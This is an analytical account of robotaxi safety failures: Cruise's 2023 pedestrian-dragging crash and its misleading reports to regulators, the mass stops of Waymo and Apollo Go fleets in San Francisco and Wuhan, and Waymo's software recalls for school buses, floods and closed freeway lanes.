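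After the first impact she tumbled over the Nissan's bonnet and roof, and the software could no longer track her reliably. It eventually braked because it detected an object in the road ahead, but it did not identify the object as the pedestrian it had tracked for more than half a minute.

Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might still have hit the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her, and that a reasonable human driver probably would have hit her too. Koopman disagrees, reading Exponent's stopping-distance analysis as showing that the robotaxi would have avoided any contact if it had braked when she landed in the lane.

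A rough calculation supports Koopman. At 18.4 mph, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in about 4.2 metres, and the pedestrian was about 6.6 metres away. That left just under 0.3 seconds to detect her and apply the brakes, but the software took about half a second to issue the braking command. Few people could have reacted in that time, but a driver who responded to the Nissan's collision would have had longer. Exponent puts reaction times to unexpected hazards at night at two to three seconds. Assuming the same braking, a driver who reacted in two seconds would have stopped in time, but one who took three would not.

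### Why the robotaxi moved again

Cruise had programmed two main responses to a collision. In an emergency stop, the car halted and stayed where it was. In an "outermost lane stop", it pulled over out of traffic to reach a minimal risk condition. The software chose between them in stages:

1. Sensors registered that something had touched the car.
2. The software classified the object as either a motor vehicle or a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian. It counted anything it could not identify as a vulnerable road user.
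3. It estimated which side of the car had been hit, using the object's tracked position just before contact.
4. It rated the severity of the collision and selected a response.

The second stage worked as intended. The software had lost the pedestrian's classification, but it still treated her as a person because of its cautious rule for unidentified objects. Exponent therefore ruled out the lost classification as a cause of the second movement.

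The error came in the third stage. The car's body hid all but one of the pedestrian's legs, which was raised and bent towards the next lane, from the lidar sensors that the collision system used. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, which it rated as less severe than a frontal one. It therefore selected the outermost lane stop.

An error in Cruise's digital map also contributed to the car's movement. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, which met the location requirement for that manoeuvre. But the map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software determined that the car still had to find an acceptable place to stop. With a correct map, the car would presumably have stayed put despite the wrong diagnosis.

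While the car was moving, a wide-angle camera on its left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Her body resisted the car's motion, and the left front wheel spun. This caused a mismatch between the wheel-speed sensors, which the software diagnosed as a vehicle fault. A fallback for malfunctions then stopped the car, although the software had not recognized that a person was trapped. Without the fault diagnosis, the car could have travelled up to 100 feet while looking for a place to pull over.

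Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The crash therefore falls mainly under ISO 21448, which covers designs that cause harm while working as specified. The mislabelled map, however, was an ordinary data error.

### Staying still, pulling over or asking for help

Pulling over was a reasonable default for minor collisions, such as a cyclist's handlebar scraping the side of a robotaxi, because a car that stays in the lane blocks traffic and may cause another crash. Human drivers usually pull over after a scrape too. San Francisco officials had repeatedly criticised Cruise because its stranded cars obstructed roads and emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that this criticism may have influenced the design.

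A human driver who feels a bump gets out and looks before moving. The robotaxi's software could recognise that it had probably hit a pedestrian, but it had no information on where she was after the impact, and so no evidence that she was clear of the wheels. Because it was not tracking a person under the car, it treated that space as empty.

| Response | If the collision was minor | If someone is under the car |
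|---|---|---|
| Stay still | Blocks a lane and risks a further crash | Avoids dragging the person, who remains trapped until rescuers arrive |
| Pull over at once | Clears the lane | Drags or crushes the person |
| Stay still and ask remote assistance | Blocks the lane until someone has checked | Avoids dragging if the assistant recognises the danger, or if the car waits when nobody answers |

Dragging a trapped person is far worse than blocking a lane unnecessarily. Let p be the probability that someone is trapped, H the harm from moving in that case, and B the harm from blocking the lane when nobody is trapped. Pulling over is the better choice only if pH is less than (1 − p)B. Suppose, for illustration, that dragging a person is 100,000 times as bad as blocking a city street for a few minutes. The software would then have to be more than 99.999% sure that nobody was under the car, and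 a glimpse of one leg could not justify that confidence. On a fast road B is much larger, because a stationary car may cause a fatal crash, so moving could be the better choice at a lower level of confidence.

Asking for help would have taken little time. Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. One of them later recalled seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and hearing the bumps. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), a paper by Koopman, argues that Cruise could have prevented the dragging by requiring remote confirmation before a car that had hit a pedestrian moved again.

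Confirmation still depends on the assistant's judgement. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise first graded the crash as minor because remote assistance had described it as a "minor collision". An assistant who believed that might have let the car pull over. The connection can also fail, or many cars can request help at once, so the car needs to stay still by default until an assistant responds.

Koopman also argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. The Tempe crash shows that a safety driver may not watch the road well enough to prevent a first impact, but stopping the car from moving again afterwards takes much less vigilance because the impact alerts the driver. Even Uber's distracted operator braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit Elaine Herzberg. A safety driver in San Francisco would probably have kept the robotaxi from moving off again.

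### The recall remedy

In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), Cruise recalled all 950 units of its driverless software. It described the defect as a collision detection system that could make a car pull over when it should remain stationary, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. The remedy was a software update, which Cruise said would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. Cruise installed the update on its supervised test cars and promised to install it on the driverless fleet before resuming service.

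The recall addressed the decision that caused the dragging, but not the events that led to the robotaxi's first contact with the pedestrian: the failure to anticipate the Nissan's collision, the loss of tracking and the late braking. NHTSA had opened a broader investigation on 16 October into whether Cruise's cars took appropriate care around pedestrians, prompted by two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Like Uber's test of its revised software on the Tempe data, Cruise's claim about the update concerned a crash its engineers already understood.

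Cruise could have stopped its fleet much sooner. On 3 October its engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the cars until they had a quick fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The driverless cars all kept running with the same flaw until California suspended the company's permits on 24 October. Cruise paused driverless operations elsewhere two days later.

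Cruise described the crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. By the Poisson reasoning used for test mileage, one event in five million miles is compatible with a true rate between one in 0.9 million miles and one in 200 million. The company's record therefore could not establish that such events were extremely rare. Even a low frequency would not have justified continuing, since the harm was severe and keeping the cars still after a collision was a simple precaution.

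### What regulators saw and heard

A regulator deciding whether a fleet may keep driving gets most of its information from the operator, so Cruise's handling of that information was part of the safety system. That handling began to fail on the night of the crash. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the impact.

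A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved, but this information did not reach Cruise's leaders that night. An engineer worked out from remote assistance data that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. By the time Cruise began briefing officials later that morning, more than 100 employees had been told about the dragging and had a 45-second video of it from nine cameras.

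| Agency | What Cruise showed | What Cruise said about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | Full video on 3 October, with connection problems | Nothing |
| NHTSA | Video on 3 October that froze or blacked out; a full copy that afternoon | Nothing at the meeting |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed on 3 October; a full copy on 13 October | Nothing at the first meeting |
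| City transport, police and fire departments | Full video on 3 October, played several times without trouble | Confirmed it when officials asked |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | Nothing on 3 October; a full copy on 19 October | Nothing on 3 October; the written reply of 19 October mentioned only the pullover |

Cruise's staff planned to let the video "speak for itself" and to answer any questions. This could work only if the video played properly and the audience noticed what happened at the end. In the NHTSA meeting, the engineer showing it paused after the initial impact to take questions and, according to at least two participants, never resumed it. Only the city departments saw the video clearly, and their officials immediately asked about the car's second movement.

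The DMV said that the footage it saw on 3 October ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees present recalled showing the full video, but one agreed with the DMV, and a forensic examination of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought that Cruise had probably played, or tried to play, the full version. The firm considered that the dispute did not matter because nobody from Cruise had told the DMV about the dragging.

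Cruise and the CPUC also disagree about whether Cruise offered to show the commission the video. A Cruise employee said he offered during a telephone call and the commission's analyst declined. The analyst stated under oath that he made no such offer, but internal Cruise messages from before the dispute support his version.

Cruise's written reports to NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash also left out the pullover and the dragging, although NHTSA's Standing General Order requires a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The paralegal who drafted both reports said he did not know about either event. Cruise included the movement in its 30-day report after GM urged it to.

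Cruise gave journalists even less information. Its staff showed them a video that ended at about the moment of impact and told them that the car "came to a complete stop immediately". They continued to do so into the afternoon of 3 October, hours after senior communications staff had learned that the statement was false. Cruise had a legitimate complaint about early news stories, which had left out the Nissan and blamed the robotaxi for the whole crash, but its own account was also misleading because it left out the dragging.

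On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's driverless permits but still allowed tests with safety drivers. It said that the car's behaviour raised doubts about how the fleet would respond to other incidents involving pedestrians, and that Cruise's omission had hindered its assessment of that risk. The DMV had learned of the second movement from another government agency.

### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

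Cruise maintained that it had acted in good faith. Vogt told the DMV's director that the company had shown the full video, but accepted that it should have pointed out the second movement. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistaken judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

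Its main argument was that Cruise would hardly have sent the full video to NHTSA and shown it to the city departments on the same day if it had planned to hide the dragging from the DMV. This is good evidence against a coordinated plan to suppress the video, but weaker evidence that everyone at Cruise wanted regulators to understand what had happened. According to notes from a preparatory meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel considered the car's movement the "biggest issue". Koopman reports that internal messages show she later approved the draft of the one-day report, which did not mention the movement. Other employees recalled colleagues expressing relief that the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

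Quinn Emanuel was also working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2024) described Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants and noted that Exponent's analysis was heavily redacted. Koopman recommended assuming that both investigations presented Cruise as favourably as possible.

In November 2024, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The admission was part of a deferred prosecution agreement, under which federal prosecutors agree to drop a charge if the company meets certain conditions. Companies sometimes accept such agreements to avoid the risk of a trial, but the admission is still stronger evidence than an internal review that Cruise had commissioned. The admission concerned Cruise's written reporting to NHTSA, so it does not establish which video the DMV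 saw.

### Penalties and the end of the service

The agreement included a $500,000 criminal fine. NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty in September 2024 for the incomplete crash reports. Cruise had offered the CPUC $75,000 in January of that year and later settled for $112,500. The three penalties came to about $2.1 million.

The business consequences were much larger. Vogt resigned and Cruise dismissed nine executives. The company also cancelled its expansion plans and laid off 24% of its staff (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). GM, which had largely left Cruise to run itself, replaced nearly all of Cruise's management (Fortune, 2024).

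Cruise resumed supervised driving in several cities during 2024 but never restarted its driverless passenger service. In December 2024, GM announced it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. GM moved Cruise's technical work into its own driver-assistance programme.

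## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together in San Francisco and Wuhan

The Cruise crash was a reason to keep a car still until a remote assistant has checked the scene, but this works only if an assistant is free. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led many of Waymo's robotaxis to request help at about the same time, and some stood in junctions and traffic lanes while they waited. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis belonging to Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan. Other drivers can usually get past one stationary car, but a hundred cars that stop for the same reason can obstruct a whole district, including the routes that ambulances and fire engines need.

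### How Waymo's cars cross a dark junction

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's blog post about the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. Sometimes a car also sends a request for remote assistance to confirm that it should proceed. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) that cars wait at the junction until an assistant responds, usually promptly.

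A car that had requested confirmation from remote staff would not move until they gave it. Clearing the junction therefore came to depend on those staff, although remote assistance is not meant to be a fallback. Waymo had introduced these confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The timeline below combines Waymo's filing, the city's records and text messages between the mayor and Waymo's co-chief executive.

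| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Some traffic signals are already dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car in the way and have to move it |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way |
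| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive about the blocked fire engine |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports to the city about stopped robotaxis reach their peak |
| 8:24 p.m. | The co-chief executive tells the mayor that all cars have pulled over or are returning to base |

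Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and met the CPUC's definition of a stop in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo said some of the stops were due to ordinary congestion rather than dark signals. The figures do not show how long the stops lasted beyond the two-minute minimum.

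SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that figure seems to be the number of stops, not the number of cars. It also reported that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. Some of those cars were parked out of the way of traffic.

### Why the queue outlasts the surge

Waymo has not disclosed how many assistants were working that evening or how long each request took. An invented example shows how such a backlog develops.

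Suppose a fleet of 800 cars has ten assistants, each of whom needs 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can clear 20 requests a minute. On a normal evening ten arrive each minute, and cars hardly wait. Then the power fails, and for ten minutes 60 requests arrive each minute. The assistants receive 600 requests and answer 200, which leaves 400 cars waiting. Even if no new requests arrive, clearing the backlog takes another 20 minutes. If the normal ten requests a minute continue, the backlog shrinks by only ten a minute and takes 40 minutes to clear.

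A company that planned for its usual workload would not expect this surge, which occurs because the cars all meet dark traffic signals at once. If the 800 cars needed help independently, at an average of ten requests a minute, more than 20 requests would arrive in only about one minute in 600, and the excess would soon clear.

The table shows how different changes would affect the invented fleet, assuming that requests stop after ten minutes.

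| Change | Cars waiting after ten minutes | Further time to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 20 minutes |
| Twice as many assistants | 200 | 5 minutes |
| Two-thirds fewer requests | 0 | None |
| Twice as many cars, same number of assistants | 1,000 | 50 minutes |

The example is simplified. Cars already waiting do not make new requests, so a real surge would weaken as more of the fleet stopped. Other effects make a real backlog worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If five cars stand in line at a junction, answering the fourth car's request does not free any car until someone has dealt with the one at the front. Smith speculated that companies may lack good systems for ranking and assigning requests when there are too many to handle. Treating each car as independent could then make delays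 longer than the staff shortage alone would explain.

### What the stopped cars blocked

The fullest account of the consequences is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the city's emergency, fire and police departments. It identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, in one case holding up a vehicle for 41 minutes.

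The ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. arrived 40 minutes late. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and at 5:55 were still asking when help would come. At the Grant Avenue fire, the first unit arrived within four minutes, but a robotaxi fully blocked the street in front of another unit. The city had messaged autonomous-vehicle companies at 5:32, telling them to avoid the area. A dispatcher was on hold with Waymo at 5:45 and still waiting at 5:53.

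Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge that had delayed its cars. The overload therefore affected both the assistance the cars needed and the hotline for reporting cars that had not received it. But the hotline had also failed earlier, during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers placed five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response. Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text.

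The city was careful about how much to blame on the robotaxis. Emergency calls were about 40% above average that day, and most were unrelated to the vehicles. A power cut also delays ambulances by knocking out traffic signals and congesting streets. But staff had little time to record obstructions, so the count of 42 is probably too low. First responders recorded moving immobilised vehicles themselves in at least four incidents, while Waymo knew of only two.

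Reports peaked after Waymo suspended its service. This can happen because a suspension stops new trips but leaves cars on the road, and they may still have to cross junctions with dark traffic lights on their way to a depot. Some of Waymo's facilities also had no power. An earlier suspension would have left fewer cars to bring back through the evening traffic.

### Waymo's explanation and its changes

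At a regulatory conference in January, Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed first responders (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). It withheld the number of stops at that meeting and disclosed it three weeks later. At a hearing in March, it apologised for the disruption.

Waymo made two main technical changes. It now marks regions that have a blackout, so that the cars' software can take the outage into account at dark signals and request confirmation less often. It also added an internal alert that warns staff when these requests suddenly increase. SFCTA's account of the March hearing also lists better training for hotline staff and a system for prioritizing operational problems. At the hearing, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote staff to vehicles.

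Reducing the requests is a sensible remedy because it can prevent the queue from forming, as in the invented example. However, it works only if Waymo recognises the event and marks the right area in time. It also addresses only dark traffic lights, and a fleet can overwhelm its assistants for many other reasons, such as an earthquake that leaves rubble in the streets.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure", not a failure of the cars' software. The timeline supports his view, since the outage had lasted hours before the backlog formed. Waymo told the CPUC that its cars had no notable problems at dark signals until about 5 p.m., and that it suspended service almost an hour later. But the software also contributed, because it set no limit on how long a car would wait for an answer before trying something else.

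### The Wuhan outage

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports of stopped Apollo Go cars at about 9 p.m. TechNode (2026) described cars in fast lanes and in the middle of elevated roads, with their hazard lights flashing. Passengers could open the doors, but some stayed inside because traffic was passing on both sides. The longest wait was nearly two hours.

One passenger told Chinese media, cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*, that a screen showed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed an SOS button, was told that staff were on their way, and got out. Others reported that the SOS button failed or that nobody answered the customer service line.

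Another passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that his 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car cited a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded, so at least one of the stopped cars could still move once it had contact with the operator.

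The likely explanation, according to press coverage, is a loss of communication. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese article marking a hundred days since the outage, states that the cars lost contact with their cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" response and stopped them where they were. It adds that several drivers behind them could not avoid a collision. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication breakdown more likely than a fault in the driving software. Neither account identifies the records it is based on.

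| Claim | Support | Official confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Cars stopped in the road and could not move | Police statement, videos | Yes |
| A "system malfunction" caused it | Preliminary police finding | Yes, without details |
| Nobody was hurt | Police statement | Yes |
| At least 100 cars stopped | A traffic officer in a video reported by The Standard; 凤凰网 gives 80 to 100 | Partly |
| Cars behind ran into the stopped cars | TechNode, 凤凰网 and videos | No |
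| Lost contact with the cloud triggered the stop | 凤凰网, Zhu and the message in Lu's car | No |

Accounts differ on whether there were collisions in Wuhan. Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026), a report by the news agency EFE, says there were no accidents. The police statement ruled out injuries but not collisions. Videos of damaged cars have circulated, so some minor collisions probably occurred.

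On 2 April a city transport official promised to publish the findings of an investigation. As of 5 September, Apollo Go had not disclosed the cause or what it had corrected, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The closest the company has come to an explanation is a remark by Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, on an earnings call in May. In the transcript in MarketBeat's *Baidu Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026), he referred to "system and operational complexities that only emerge at larger scale" and said Baidu used such situations to strengthen its operations. His prepared remarks did not mention Wuhan.

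### The suspension and the return of permits

Apollo Go stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan on 1 April. That month, Chinese authorities suspended new robotaxi licences, so no company could add driverless cars, start trials or enter new cities. They also ordered a safety review, which finished in late June. By 23 July, permits were being issued again in some cities, and one of the first went to another company, Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen (The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026)).

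Residents saw Apollo Go cars on Wuhan's streets again from early July, some with safety drivers. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that people could order rides in three districts by 3 August. FintecDaily described the return as limited and tentative, mainly on suburban roads away from the busy centre.

Operating in a smaller area with lighter traffic reduces the harm another mass stop could do. It does not make a stop less likely if the cause was a lost connection, because a cloud failure can affect a car on a quiet road as easily as one in the centre. Regulators may have seen a convincing fix during the review, but the public cannot judge it. China's new draft safety standard addresses the suspected weakness by requiring cars to cope on their own when communications or remote assistance fail.

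### San Francisco on 4 July 2026

Waymo made changes after the blackout, and half a year later its cars encountered a different kind of disruption. Large crowds came to see fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge, which was closed to traffic. Afterwards, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in and around the Presidio, a park beside the bridge (ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026)). Many people in the area also lost mobile phone service.

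Some of the cars then ran out of charge. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reported that crews needed several hours to reach and clear the stranded cars. An electric car uses little energy to stand still, but its computers, sensors and heating keep drawing power. A hypothetical car with 9 kWh left that uses 3 kW while waiting would run out in three hours. If it was about to return for charging when the jam began, it may not reach a charger in time. Once its battery is empty, neither a software update nor a remote assistant can move it out of the way, so a "stable, stopped condition" can get worse with time.

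A disabled Waymo at Lake and Arguello streets left a line of other Waymos waiting behind it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Human drivers further back gradually realised that the robotaxis would not move and overtook them one at a time. More than 30 Waymos also filled the only parking area for the show.

Waymo blamed extreme congestion, and told Gazetteer SF (*Take me Waymo, I’m home*) that unplanned road closures had contributed. Both explanations are plausible, since thousands of people were trying to leave by the same few roads, but San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state that the cars had struggled with the traffic even before the fireworks began. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) also quotes Waymo's reply that it had successfully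 supported other major events, including World Cup matches.

Koopman told ABC7 that Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, so they could not free 100 cars at once even with a working connection. Waymo has not published figures for 4 July like those it gave for the blackout, so it is unclear how many cars were waiting for assistance, how many had lost their connection, and how many were stuck behind other vehicles.

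### One cause and many cars

All three events were common-cause failures, but they reached the cars in different ways.

| | San Francisco, December 2025 | Wuhan, March 2026 | San Francisco, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | Power cut that darkened signals | "System malfunction", probably a lost cloud connection | Crowds, closures and congestion, with poor phone service |
| What failed or ran short | Remote assistants' time | Probably the connection itself | Room to move, and charge in some cars |
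| Scale | 829 cars in the area, 1,593 long stops | At least 100 cars | Dozens of cars |
| Main consequences | Blocked emergency crews and public transport | Passengers stranded on fast roads | Hours of gridlock, trapped shuttle buses |
| Operator's explanation | Detailed filing and public hearing | None that names a cause | Short statements |

In Wuhan, the probable fault was that Apollo Go had built every car to depend on a central platform. The San Francisco blackout started outside Waymo's system and became a fleet problem because many cars needed help from the same group of people. On 4 July, the cars were on the same few crowded roads, and one disabled vehicle was enough to hold up those behind it.

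The event that stops the cars can also disable their backup. The December power cut darkened traffic signals, affected Waymo's own facilities and, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), knocked out mobile networks. Waymo attributed the delays to a backlog of requests, so lost connections may have played little part. A longer or wider outage could still cause a surge in requests while leaving fewer ways to answer them.

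The same problem affects the roads that emergency crews use. Suppose a hospital has three access roads and a stopped robotaxi blocks each of them 1% of the time. If the blockages are independent, all three roads are blocked at once one millionth of the time. If one power cut stops cars on every road, the chance of losing all three is close to the chance of a power cut. Data on individual cars would not show whether the blockages are independent.

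Operating limits and tests mostly concern single vehicles, so they offer little protection against a fleet stopping together. Waymo had designed its cars to handle dark signals, so encountering them would not have registered as an ODD exit. A thousand test runs through dark junctions, with an assistant available each time, would have suggested that the arrangement worked. Fleet mileage also helps little, because the evening of 20 December provided only one observation of how the fleet copes with a blackout of that size, however many cars were on the road.

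San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of a fleet, and to require exercises with public agencies to test them. In a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail, Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, proposed extra permit conditions for large fleets. Cummings also wanted companies to have backup remote operations. Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's rulemaking needed to address. That position is hard to maintain after 4 July, because the earlier remedy dealt with one cause of mass stopping and a different cause appeared within seven months.

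### Whether stopping avoided something worse

An industry source quoted by FintecDaily defended the Wuhan stop as a deliberate safety strategy and compared it with Waymo's behaviour in San Francisco. The reasoning has some force, because a car that has lost its connection may be about to lose another function, and a car that misjudges a dark junction can kill someone. The Wuhan police reported no injuries, and neither San Francisco's filing nor the press accounts attribute any to the stopped Waymos.

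However, three mass stops without a known injury are weak evidence that such stops are safe. Even if each stop had a 63% chance of injuring someone, three in a row would cause no injuries 5% of the time. Delaying an ambulance can also cause harm that is not recorded as a crash, so Waymo's crash rates, which show a large overall benefit, do not include it.

The cars may also have been able to do something other than stop in the lane or drive on, the two options compared in the defence. Zhu argued that cars in Wuhan should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. If only the connection failed, their sensors and driving software were still working, and Lu's car did eventually leave the carriageway. Under the Stanford proposal on minimal risk conditions, the cars would have been expected to stop out of traffic on most of those roads. If a deeper fault had disabled the driving software, stopping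 in the lane may have been the best they could do. No cause has been published, so outsiders cannot tell which kind of failure occurred.

Discussing San Francisco, Smith says that a car that simply pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, is arguably Level 3 instead of Level 4. His test seems fair, but a short pause at a dark junction is ordinary driving, so the difficulty is deciding how long a pause must last to count.

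William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance. He told the San Francisco Chronicle, in an article that Mass Transit republished as *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been free to proceed without confirmation. Waymo says its cars recognise dark signals confidently in most contexts, which supports his view. But removing every check would also remove those that catch real mistakes, and Waymo has not published how often an assistant told a car not to proceed.

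A confirmation check improves safety about as much whether it takes ten seconds or 20 minutes, but waiting does more harm with every car that joins the queue. Even a long wait is justified when a person may be trapped under a robotaxi, as in the Cruise crash. At a junction where the traffic lights are out but the view is clear, a car that has waited a minute or two could proceed slowly as at a four-way stop, or turn off the road and park.

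## Waymo's recalls for school buses, floods and closed freeway lanes

Like mass stopping, three other problems returned in Waymo's fleet after the company had applied a remedy, and they took much the same form as before. Its cars drove past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes. By Waymo's own count, the fleet has 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers.

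Waymo filed six recalls between May 2025 and November 2026. In an ordinary recall, owners take their cars to a dealer. Waymo owns its whole fleet and updates the software wirelessly, so its recall filings are mainly a public record of what went wrong and how the company corrected it.

| Filed | Defect | Vehicles | Remedy at the time of filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Could hit gates, chains and similar barriers | About 1,200 | Software update, complete since December 2024 |
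| December 2025 | Could drive past a stopped school bus | 3,067 | Software update, complete since 17 November |
| May 2026 | Could drive into deep water on faster roads | 3,791 | Narrower ODD; final fix to follow |
| June 2026 | Could enter freeway work zones at speed | 3,871 | No freeways; software update followed within weeks |
| 19 November 2026 | Could enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving | 4,488 | No freeways; final fix to follow |
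| 19 November 2026 | Could disregard an officer's signal to stop | 4,488 | Software update, complete since 6 November |

In three of the six cases, Waymo had already updated every car before it filed. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, which covers the earliest recall, the whole fleet had the improved software by 26 December 2024, and the company's Safety Board decided on a recall more than four months later "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations". In the other three cases, Waymo had no finished fix, so it narrowed the ODD as an interim remedy.

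### School buses and the August 2025 software release

When a school bus picks up or drops off children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped while these signals are on. Waymo's cars usually slowed or stopped, but some started moving again too early.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the school bus violations to a conflict between two rules. The software has features that keep a car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. These features had not caused this problem before a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that release, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. Because a change to one part of the program caused a violation in another, the miles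 that earlier releases had driven around school buses were poor evidence of how the new one would behave.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September, a car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus and halted. It then drove round the front of the bus and down its left side while students were getting off on the right, as NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. The fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

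Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October the company decided to issue a fix before its next regular release, and it installed the fix on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It reported no collisions.

The Austin Independent School District wrote on 20 November that it had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars since the school year began. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Atlanta's schools reported six violations between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The August release cannot have caused any incident from the spring. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect, which suggests that some of the violations had other causes.

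### Violations after the update

Austin's letter listed five incidents in November that happened after Waymo said it had updated its software. The rollout took 12 days, so some of those cars may not have received the update yet. That does not explain an incident on 1 December, when a car passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute (Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo*). On 19 December, another car slowed but did not stop while an adult and a child crossed in front of it near a school bus. By then, the local broadcaster KXAN had counted at least 22 violations in Austin, with children visible in seven of the videos (The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*).

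Waymo said it had seen "material improvement" since the update. Austin's figures are consistent with that but do not establish it. The school district recorded 19 violations in roughly three months, then about three in the next four weeks, when the earlier rate would have produced about six. The drop could easily be chance, and schools were closed for Thanksgiving during part of those four weeks.

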